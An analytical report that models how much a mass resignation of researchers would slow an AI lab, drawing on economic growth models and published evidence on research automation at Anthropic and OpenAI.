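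A very small survey suggests that the effect of a mass resignation depends heavily on who leaves. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress, asked eight AI researchers to compare a lab where everyone is as good as the median employee with one where everyone is as good as the best. Forethought reports that the median guess was that the second lab would move six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, a lab that kept its best tenth would do much better than you would expect from its headcount, and one that kept only average people could do worse.

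An experiment would be more convincing than any of these surveys. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, varying AI labour instead of human labour. In September 2026 they still listed such experiments among the data they wanted from labs. Theorists have meanwhile had to build models without this evidence. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves out experiment compute, which the paper acknowledges could be a bottleneck.

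### The loss under each estimate

The table shows how much research input a lab would lose if cognitive labour fell by 90 per cent and experiment compute stayed the same. These new calculations assume that agents replace none of the lost work and that the lab had no backlog of ideas waiting for compute. A staff share of 0.25 is close to what OpenAI's spending suggested, and 0.5 is the weight that Forethought uses.

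| Source of the estimate | σ_c | Loss, staff share 0.25 | Loss, staff share 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 29% | 54% |
| Forethought, upper end | 1 | 44% | 68% |
| Forethought, lower end | 0.83 | 49% | 72% |
| Epoch, from US manufacturing | 0.7 | 56% | 76% |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | near 0 | 90% | 90% |

The disagreement between Epoch and Forethought matters much less for a mass resignation than for an intelligence explosion. With unlimited thinking, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 limits the speed-up to sixfold, while an elasticity of 1 sets no limit. For a 90 per cent loss of staff with a staff share of 0.5, research slows by 76 per cent if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 68 per cent if it is 1. Reducing the staff share to 0.25 changes the result more, so for a mass resignation it would be more useful to find out how much researchers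 contribute now than to settle that dispute.

The bottom row is also where slack matters most. In the example with 1,000 researchers, whose ideas could have used three times the available computing power, the loss would be 70 per cent instead of 90. A compute shortage therefore protects the lab much better from the first departures than from a mass resignation.

Values between 0.7 and 1 seem most plausible. The estimate of 2.58 leaves out the rising cost of useful experiments, and the estimate near zero depends on an invented data series for research compute. But the case for 0.7 to 1 is not strong, because it rests on an analogy with factories and one author's judgement about how fast research could go. The pace of research would also fall by less than research input, because some work is duplicated.

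### Spending the saved salaries on chips

A lab that loses most of its staff could spend the money it saves on their pay on more compute. In the earlier calculation, which used the narrowest figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2024, the savings could buy 63 per cent more of it. The increase is smaller with the broader figures. If staff cost $1.5 billion and experiments $4.5 billion, 90 per cent of the staff bill would pay for 30 per cent more experiment compute.

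Even that is optimistic, because the $1.5 billion includes equity and a cloud provider will want cash. The company could sell the shares it would have given to employees, if investors still wanted them after the researchers had gone. The $700 million in reported salaries alone would buy 14 per cent more compute.

Suppose the lab gets the full 30 per cent increase in computing power and staff have a share of 0.25. The extra chips then cut the loss of research input from 29 to 9 per cent if σ_c is 2.58, from 44 to 32 per cent if it is 1, and from 56 to 50 per cent if it is 0.7. If σ_c is near zero, they make no difference. Spending the departed staff's pay on chips therefore helps most when the resignation does the least harm.

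The world has enough chips to give a large lab 30 per cent more compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. Even if OpenAI had used all its compute for experiments, a 30 per cent increase would have taken less than 5 per cent of the world's supply. However, other companies were already using most of the rest. Labs normally reserve capacity a year or more ahead, and one that needed it quickly would have to outbid those companies. Epoch AI also expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less to rent.

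Someone at the lab would also need to find a use for the new chips. With 30 per cent more compute and a tenth of the staff, each remaining researcher would have thirteen times as much compute as before. Management might do better to spend the money on persuading some of the researchers who resigned to come back.

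## How the loss depends on the share of tasks AI can do

Most of the losses calculated so far assume that cognitive labour falls by 90 per cent. If nine-tenths of the staff leave a lab with capable agents, its cognitive labour should fall by less than that, because the agents will keep doing the tasks they can do. The size of the fall depends on how much the tasks that only people can do delay the others.

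### Tasks that need each other

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, published *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Its formula gives research output for any number of staff, so it can be used to compare a fully staffed lab with one that has lost nearly all its staff, although the paper doesn't consider resignations.

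The model treats research as a large number of tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only the automated share, α. On a task that AI can do, agents and people are perfect substitutes, so their labour, measured in researcher-equivalents, adds together. It is harder to make up for too little work on one task with more work on another. A lab that writes twice as much code but has nobody to interpret the results isn't twice as productive. The task elasticity, σ_t, measures how well work on one task can substitute for work on another, and lies between 0 and 1 in this model.

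As long as α is below a threshold, cognitive labour is

G = [α^(1/σ_t) × X^((σ_t − 1)/σ_t) + (1 − α)^(1/σ_t) × L^((σ_t − 1)/σ_t)]^(σ_t/(σ_t − 1))

The *X* term covers the tasks that agents do, and the *L* term covers the tasks left to people. Because σ_t is below 1, the exponents on *X* and *L* are negative, so each term grows as its kind of labour becomes scarcer. The factors α^(1/σ_t) and (1 − α)^(1/σ_t) account for the share of tasks that agents and staff each cover. The exponent outside the brackets is also negative, so it converts the combined scarcity back into an amount of labour.

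The threshold is α* = X ÷ (L + X), the point at which every task gets the same amount of labour, whether agents or people do it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, agents that do as much work as 10,000 researchers, and 100 tasks of equal size. Its threshold is 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or 0.909. If AI can do 90 of the tasks, each of those gets 111 researchers' worth of agents, and each of the other ten gets 100 people. If AI can do 99, the lab does best by putting 110 people on the last task and the other 890 alongside the agents, so that every task gets 110 researchers' worth of labour. Above the threshold, *G* is therefore L + X.

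*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) used the same formula for a whole economy, with machines in place of agents. It started from a 1998 model by Zeira, in which output is proportional to K^α × L^(1−α), where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and α is the automated share of tasks. In Zeira's model, the percentage of output lost in a mass resignation of a given size would depend only on α. Losing 90 per cent of the workers would reduce output to 0.1^(1−α) of its old level, a loss of 21 per cent at α = 0.9, however many machines there were.

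Aghion and colleagues made the tasks harder to substitute for one another because the economist William Baumol had observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up a growing share. Whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may therefore limit growth. They call this a "weak link" production function. In a lab with many agents, the weak links are the tasks that still need people.

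### One case in full

The percentages from here on were calculated for this report with this formula. They use σ_t = 0.61, the paper's central value, unless another value is given.

Take a lab where α is 0.9 and AI labour is worth 10 times the staff. If the original staff counts as 1, then *L* is 1 and *X* is 10. The three powers in the formula are 1.639, −0.639 and −1.564. Before anybody leaves:

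agents' part = 0.9^1.639 × 10^−0.639 = 0.841 × 0.229 = 0.193

staff's part = 0.1^1.639 × 1^−0.639 = 0.023

G = (0.193 + 0.023)^−1.564 = 11.0

When 90 per cent of the staff leave, *L* falls to 0.1 and the agents' part stays the same:

staff's part = 0.1^1.639 × 0.1^−0.639 = 0.100

G = (0.193 + 0.100)^−1.564 = 6.8

Cognitive labour falls by 38 per cent. If 900 people left a lab of 1,000, it would lose the equivalent of 4,200 researchers' work, because much of the agents' output is of little use when so few people remain to do the tasks that go with it.

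Here too, scaling up the effect of a small resignation would underestimate the effect of a mass one. Losing the first 1 per cent of staff reduces *G* by about 0.11 per cent, and multiplying that by 90 would predict that losing 90 per cent of staff reduces *G* by only 10 per cent.

### The automated share does not settle it

The table repeats the calculation for other labs. Each figure is the fall in cognitive labour when 90 per cent of the staff leave.

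| Automated share (α) | AI labour equal to staff | 10 times staff | 100 times staff | 1,000 times staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 79% | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 38% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 17% | 44% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 45% | 8% | 5% | 19% |

The loss shrinks or stays the same down each column, as AI becomes able to do more tasks. More surprisingly, across the row for α = 0.9, having ten times as many agents raises the loss from 38 to 70 per cent. Knowing only that AI can do 90 per cent of a lab's research tasks is therefore not enough to tell whether the lab would lose about a third of its cognitive labour or most of it.

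The rows reverse direction because staff both add labour to tasks that agents can do and do the tasks that agents can't. When there are few agents, losing the added labour matters most. With AI labour equal to staff labour and α at 0.9 or more, the loss is 45 per cent, the same as in the earlier example where agents could do every task. As the number of agents grows, the loss depends less on the added labour and more on the tasks only staff can do.

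The 100-task example helps explain the difference between 38 and 70 per cent. At α = 0.9, with agents equivalent to 10,000 researchers, the resignation leaves 10 people on each human-only task, compared with agents equivalent to 111 researchers on each of the others. With agents equivalent to 100,000 researchers, the comparison is 10 to 1,111, and that lab was already short of people before anyone resigned.

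At α = 0.99, there is only one task that AI can't do. In the lab with agents worth 10,000 researchers, the 100 people who stay can all work on that task, which needs almost exactly that many. The lab loses the 890 people who were helping the agents, and its research slows by 8 per cent.

A lab can lose a larger share of its cognitive labour than another lab and still have more left. At α = 0.9, the lab with agents worth 100,000 researchers falls from 68,000 researchers' worth of cognitive labour to 21,000, while the lab with agents worth 10,000 falls from 11,000 to 6,800. After losing most of its staff, the first lab still has nearly twice what the second had before the resignations. But a lab competes with rivals that have similar agents, and relative to them the first lab would have lost 70 per cent.

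### When agents are abundant

If the number of agents grows without limit while AI still can't do some of the tasks, *G* doesn't grow without limit. Tadepalli proves that it can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ_t))

This ceiling is proportional to *L*, so a lab with enough agents to be close to it loses almost exactly the same fraction of its cognitive labour as of its staff. If 90 per cent of the staff leave, the lab loses about 90 per cent of its cognitive labour, whether the human-only share is a half or a thousandth.

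This odd result follows from the assumption that agents can't do the remaining tasks at all. One would otherwise expect a lab with almost unlimited AI labour to need its staff least. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the everyday example of inverting matrices. Computers do this extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert, so a faster computer doesn't help until someone has decided.

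How much this matters for a particular lab depends on how close it is to its ceiling. For 1,000 staff, the ceiling is about 5,900 researchers' worth of cognitive labour at α = 0.5, about 370,000 at α = 0.9, and about 134 million at α = 0.99. A mass resignation divides each of these by ten, so the ceiling at α = 0.9 falls to 37,000. The lab that had 68,000 researchers' worth before the resignation could not fully recover, however many agents it added. The lab that had 11,000 could fully recover by raising its AI labour from 10,000 to about 22,000, if it could get enough chips.

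When AI can do 99 per cent of tasks (α = 0.99), the abundant-agent result has little practical relevance. A lab with 1,000 staff would need agents that do the work of about 160 million researchers before a mass resignation removed 80 per cent of its cognitive labour. At α = 0.5, a lab loses 79 per cent even when its agents do no more work than its staff.

Some historical evidence suggests that improving machines adds little to productivity if they keep doing the same tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The calculation assumes that tasks are strong complements, so it can't prove that they are. It also depends on a record of which tasks firms automated each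 year. Jones and Tonetti got this record from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

### From cognitive labour to research

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. The lab keeps its chips after the resignation, so its research input falls by less than its cognitive labour. Under Cobb-Douglas with the labour share of 0.41 from OpenAI's 2024 spending, research input is proportional to G^0.41, where G is cognitive labour. In the worked case, the lab keeps 62 per cent of its cognitive labour and 82 per cent of its research input (0.62^0.41 = 0.82), a fall of 18 per cent. A 70 per cent fall in cognitive labour reduces research input by 39 per cent, and an 87 per cent fall reduces it by 57 per cent. With λ = 0.5 to allow for duplicated work, the 18 per cent fall in research input in the worked case slows the pace of research by 9 per cent.

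Cognitive labour's true share could be lower or higher than 0.41. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, research input would fall by 15 per cent instead of 18. But the 0.41 leaves out what a lab spends on running agents, which is also cognitive labour. If including that spending raised the share to 0.6, research input would fall by 25 per cent.

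Lowering the compute elasticity σ_c from 1 to 0.7 increases the fall in research input only from 18 to 19 per cent. With σ_c near zero, research input would fall by the full 38 per cent at a lab with no spare cognitive labour, but would not fall at a lab with 1.6 times as much cognitive labour as its chips could use.

### How far one task makes up for another

σ_t affects the result more than any other number here apart from α and *X*, but Tadepalli writes that no estimate of it exists for AI research. The 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, which allows anything from 0.17 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All of these values are based on studies of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole.

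Jones and Tonetti argue for a much lower value, 0.3. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks machines already do, and they also automate more tasks. Studies of capital and labour measure both responses, but σ_t should include only the first, so their estimates are an upper bound on σ_t. The recent estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.4 to 0.7, and a survey of the whole literature argues for a mean of 0.3.

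They also cite American businesses' spending on computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other kinds of work, businesses should have shifted much more of their spending to it as it became cheaper.

The next table shows how much the loss depends on the share of tasks AI can do. The last row is Zeira's model, in which the number of agents makes no difference.

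| Task elasticity (σ_t) | α = 0.9, AI labour 10 times staff | α = 0.9, 100 times staff | α = 0.99, 100 times staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 90% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 83% | 8% |
| 0.61 | 38% | 70% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 60% | 4% |
| 0.83 | 25% | 35% | 3% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 2% |

If Jones and Tonetti are right about σ_t, the lab in the worked case loses 76 per cent of its cognitive labour instead of 38 per cent. Even with 99 per cent of tasks automated, a lab with many agents could lose 39 per cent.

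Research in an AI lab may be more flexible than the whole economy, though. σ_t is low if a person has to check each piece of the agents' work before anyone can use it, and higher if unchecked work is still worth something or if agents can test ten options instead of waiting for somebody to choose the best. Labs probably have some work of both kinds, so a value between 0.3 and 0.67 seems reasonable. As σ_t rises across that range, the loss in the worked case falls from 76 per cent to 33 per cent.

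### If AI can do the remaining tasks badly

The model assumes that AI either can do a task or can't do it at all. Real agents can often do a task, but less well than people. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in their model of the economy, where machines and people can each do every task, but with different productivity, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper for each task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a world in which computing power can do all economically valuable work at some cost. To calculate the output of each kind of work in the accompanying slides, Restrepo divides the compute spent on it by the amount that matches one unit of human labour, then adds the human labour spent on it.

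Suppose that agents can do the last tenth of the tasks, but that it takes ten researchers' worth of agents to match one person on them. The lab with 1,000 staff and agents worth 100,000 researchers would assign about 14 per cent of its agents to those tasks even before the resignation, because it has so few people, and would move more over afterwards. Each member of staff is worth ten units of AI labour, so the resignation reduces the lab's cognitive labour from 110,000 units to 101,000. This is a fall of 8 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when the agents cannot do those tasks at all.

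The loss is much smaller if agents can do the remaining tasks at all, even very poorly. If it takes a hundred units of AI labour to match one person on the last tenth of the tasks, the same lab loses 43 per cent. The reduction is smaller for a lab with fewer agents. With AI labour worth 10 times the staff, the loss falls from 38 to 29 per cent if agents are a tenth as good as people on the remaining tasks. If they are a hundredth as good, the loss stays at 38 per cent, because the agents are more useful on the tasks they already do.

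More agents push the loss towards 90 per cent if AI can't do some tasks at all, but eventually towards zero if it can do every task, however inefficiently. Restrepo reaches the same conclusion for the economy. As computing power expands, output becomes linear in compute and labour, and workers' share of income tends to zero. For a lab with very many agents, whether AI can do the remaining tasks at all therefore matters more than whether α is 0.9 or 0.95.

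More agents can make up for poor ones only if the problem is that the agents are slow or expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the idea that quantity always makes up for quality. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. Yet the paper treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task, which it calls a more palatable assumption. That seems fair for debugging, where a hundred attempts may find what one good attempt would have, and a test shows which attempt worked. It is much less convincing for choosing a research direction, because even if a hundred mediocre opinions include the right one, the lab still needs somebody who can recognise it.

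A lab would also give agents more tasks after a mass resignation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when the machine's productivity relative to a worker's exceeds its cost relative to the worker's. When workers become scarce, each hour of their time is worth more, so machines take over tasks that weren't worth automating before. The share of work that agents do in a fully staffed lab may therefore understate the share they could do, because experienced engineers might still be doing tasks, such as reviewing training runs, that agents could take over.

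### Who stays, and what they can do

The model treats staff as interchangeable, so the 10 per cent who stay supply exactly 10 per cent of the human work. If they had supplied half of the work on the human-only tasks before the resignation, the loss in the worked case would be 9 per cent. If they were half as productive as the average, it would be 53 per cent. With AI labour at 100 times the staff, the loss would be 24 per cent in the first case and 82 per cent in the second, compared with 70 per cent for an average group. At α = 0.9, who stays can therefore matter as much as a tenfold difference in the number of agents.

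The model also assumes that people can move freely to wherever the lab needs them most. In the lab at α = 0.99 with agents worth 10,000 researchers, only 110 of the 1,000 staff worked on the last human-only task before the resignation. If people resigned at the same rate in all parts of the lab, 11 of those 110 would remain. The formula assumes that the other 89 remaining staff, who had been working alongside the agents, can switch to that task at once and do it just as well. If they can't, the loss rises from 8 to 12 per cent.

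Specialisation makes the loss worse when the human-only tasks differ from each other, as they surely do. Somebody who can tell whether a result will hold up in a larger model may not know how to rescue an unstable training run. Suppose that in the worked case half of the human-only tasks keep 19 per cent of their staff, the other half keep 1 per cent, and nobody can switch between them. The lab has still lost 90 per cent of its staff, but its cognitive labour falls by 68 per cent instead of 38 per cent.

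If even a small share of the human-only tasks lost all their people, the formula would put the lab's research at zero. A real lab would have someone else or an AI agent do those tasks badly rather than stop research.

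## How much of the leading labs' research is automated now

Nobody has measured α at a leading lab. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as unobserved, because there is no full list of AI research tasks or record of which ones AI can do. The labs publish related figures, such as how much of their code AI writes and how many hours their agents run. But these measure different things, and depending on which figures one chose, one could argue for an α of a quarter or of nine-tenths. A more informative measure may be how much faster a lab improves its models with AI's help than it would without it. METR published an estimate of this for Anthropic in November 2026.

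### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright published in September 2026, comes closest to a direct measurement of α. They divided the company's work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated each category. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

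At AL4, the level the index calls "leading", Claude leads the work and people supervise it. A task at this level would probably continue after a mass resignation if the supervisor only reads and approves a final report, but it might not if she has to correct Claude's course twice a day. So 26 per cent may be too high an estimate of α.

The 26 per cent figure may also be too low. Claude can do most of a task without leading it, and none of that work counts towards the figure. The way Anthropic weights its categories may matter too. α weights work by the time people would need to do it without AI. Suppose a team's work would take 100 hours without AI, half of it coding. If agents take over the coding and staff spend five hours checking it, coding makes up 5 of the 55 hours that staff still work, or 9 per cent rather than 50. If Anthropic weights its categories by how staff spend their time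 now, the index understates α, and the gap widens as automation proceeds.

Outsiders can't correct for any of this because Anthropic publishes only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings. Tadepalli could not use the index in his model for the same reason.

### Code is the easiest part to count

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is far higher than 26 per cent because coding is the part of research that AI does best. If coding took 40 per cent of researchers' time before AI, automating 80 per cent of it would make α only 0.32. Anthropic's code output has also grown eightfold, but The Decoder reports that this overstates the gain in productivity.

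As Claude writes more code, people have more to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole system speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If coding took half of all research time and agents made it instant, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long.

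A mass resignation would remove most of the reviewers. The lab could let unreviewed code pile up, have other agents review it, or merge it unread. How much of the work AI can do without people therefore depends partly on how many mistakes the lab's leaders will accept, and they might accept more than they do today if they had just lost nine-tenths of their staff.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

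OpenAI also published some of the most detailed figures on how a lab uses agents. At the start of 2026, its median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked.

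The 3.1 figure counts hours, while AI labour, *X*, counts useful work in researcher-equivalents, so *X* could be well above or below three times the staff. An agent may write in an hour what would take a person a day, or it may spend the hour on an approach that fails. Several agents may also try the same thing. The figure does show that agents are plentiful at OpenAI.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Use of agents grew in all six between January and August, notably for technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers also ask each other for less help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of what agents wrote. That may be partly because a plan takes much less text than a program,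 and the share doesn't show how well agents would plan if nobody else were there to do it.

The agents also need help with longer tasks. In the six months before the announcement, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure covers only successful tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, presumably because they thought it might succeed.

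The α this implies depends on how finely one divides the work. Suppose an agent works on a six-hour task and a researcher steps in for ten minutes. Counted as a whole, the task is one that AI can't do without people, but counted by the minute, AI did 97 per cent of it. The minute count is fairer if the researcher only corrected a file name that the agent would eventually have found. But she may have pointed out that the agent was testing the wrong thing, in which case the rest of the work would have been wasted without her. OpenAI's count does not distinguish between these cases.

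### Agents left alone with a research question

After a mass resignation, agents would often have nobody to correct them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents under roughly that condition. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

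The agents did all the engineering without human help, including building what they needed and running the experiments, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. This fits well with an earlier idea that AI would automate routine coding first. But it also means that a lab run by such agents could keep its chips running for months and learn very little.

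Two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also chose them for their quality, so the questions were probably harder than most of a lab's everyday work. Much of a lab's research consists of well-defined jobs, such as finding out why a training run slowed down. The result is evidence that α is clearly below 1, but it can't show how far below, because that depends on how much of the researchers' time went on the engineering.

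Tadepalli uses the length of tasks in place of the missing list. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, α is the fraction of all working hours spent on the shorter tasks. This method gives the rate at which α changes, but not its current level. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work, so an α of 0.5 would rise to 0.8.

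The 60 per cent figure is based on the 96 tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, not on records of how lab researchers spend their time. Tadepalli gives a range of about 30 to 73 per cent. The time horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, so a lab without staff would need a person or an agent to identify the failures.

### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approaches the question through the pace of progress instead. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

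thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main conclusions. As of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

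According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

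A few months earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious in public, acknowledging in its August risk report that AI had brought a significant speed-up, but one of less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The figure mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI compressed two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early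 warning threshold.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarized that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model think they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was the average in METR's interviews and informal polls, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet the pace of progress had only doubled.

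People may be overestimating AI's effect on their work. In earlier research that METR cites, participants overestimated its effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it recommended a larger sample and more precise answer options for the staff survey. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

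But cognitive labour may also matter less to the pace of progress than researchers suppose. Anthropic once estimated that AI's boost to productivity would have to be roughly ten times as large as it was then to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up of everyone's work, but guesses that fivefold would be enough. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, where research input is proportional to G^w, the weight *w* on cognitive labour would be 0.19 if doubling progress took a 40-fold speed-up and 0.43 if it took a fivefold one. The latter is close to the 0.41 from OpenAI's 2024 spending.

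These two explanations have very different consequences for a mass resignation. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. With *w* at 0.41 and no duplicated work, this takes only 3.5 times the cognitive labour that the staff supply alone, and the self-reports are more than three times too high. Losing 90 per cent of the staff would then reduce research input by about 58 per cent, assuming agents worth ten times the staff. If the staff really are 12 times as productive, *w* must be about 0.21, and the same loss would reduce research input by about 29 per cent, assuming agents worth 20 times the staff.

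### The automated share that a doubling implies

The speed-up also gives a rough estimate of α. If AI could do only a few tasks, no number of agents could have multiplied the pace by 1.67, because the tasks left to staff would have limited it. The table shows the α needed for that speed-up in the task model, with a task elasticity of 0.61. These are new calculations and not METR's.

| Weight on cognitive labour (w) | Cognitive labour, relative to staff alone | α, fewest possible agents | α, agents worth 10 times staff | α, unlimited agents |
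|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 2.3 times | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.41 | 3.5 times | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 times | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

α is lower on the right because a lab with more agents can reach the same pace while people still do more of the tasks. In the middle row, the fewest agents that could explain the speed-up are worth 2.5 times the staff, and they would have to be useful on 71 per cent of the work.

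The estimate of α depends heavily on how much the pace has risen, which METR is uncertain about. With *w* at 0.41 and agents worth ten times the staff, α would be 0.19 if the pace had risen 1.3-fold and 0.63 if it had tripled. The task elasticity affects α less than it affected the loss from a resignation. With unlimited agents, lowering it from 0.67 to 0.3 raises the middle row's α from 0.34 to 0.58.

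The table probably understates the speed-up of algorithmic research, because training compute did not contribute to the acceleration. If algorithms previously tripled in efficiency each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled for the total pace to double. The middle row would then require 7.5 times the staff's cognitive labour, and an α of 0.68 if agents are worth ten times the staff. Duplicated work would raise the requirement further.

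The α in the table could instead be too high. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for labs to train AI on, so progress on everything else may have sped up less. The model also counts any part of a task that an agent does for a researcher as automated. If the agent needed her instructions to do its part, α is higher than the share AI could do after she left.

### A range for α

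An α between 0.4 and 0.8 seems defensible for Anthropic in October 2026, with 0.6 as a rough midpoint. A value below 0.4 is hard to reconcile with agents doing all the engineering on a research paper, writing most of a lab's code and accounting for most of a doubling in its pace. People still had to step in on so many tasks of less than a day that a value above 0.8 is also hard to justify. OpenAI's figures fit the same range, but nobody has published an outside estimate of its pace to compare with METR's.

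AI labour is even harder to estimate. It could be as little as 2.5 times the staff's labour, the lowest figure consistent with a weight of 0.41, or more than 11 times if the staff are right about their productivity. If agents supplied ten times as much labour as the staff, a 90 per cent resignation would reduce cognitive labour by 89 per cent at an α of 0.4, 85 per cent at 0.6 and 67 per cent at 0.8. On present evidence, agents would replace rather little of the lost cognitive labour, and the lab would depend more on its chips to soften the loss.

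The largest uncertainty is how agents would perform if nobody corrected them, since nearly all the labs' data comes from agents working with people. Another problem is that α weights tasks by how long they take. Choosing which ideas go into the next large training run might take senior staff only a few days, so it would hardly affect α, yet a bad choice could waste months of computing. Relying on an α of 0.8 could therefore lead to underestimating how much a mass resignation would slow a lab.

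α is also a moving target. By Tadepalli's central estimate, one more doubling of the time horizon would raise it from 0.6 to 0.84, and METR's figures put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Anthropic had already finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its staff may be working with better agents than those behind most of the published figures.

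## What happened when scientific teams lost key people

Most of the calculations so far assume that researchers are interchangeable and that those who stay work as well as before, even after most of their colleagues have left. Economists have tested both assumptions with natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a sudden death, removes people from a team. They compare the remaining colleagues with similar people who lost no colleagues. None of these experiments took place at an AI lab, and the people in them had no AI agents to help them.

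### Neighbours and collaborators

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing scientists from German universities. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2011) uses the dismissals to measure how much physicists, chemists and mathematicians depended on their colleagues. Waldinger compiled data on the scientists at every German university from 1925 to 1938. The scientists who kept their posts did not become less productive when they lost colleagues at their own university, even very good ones.

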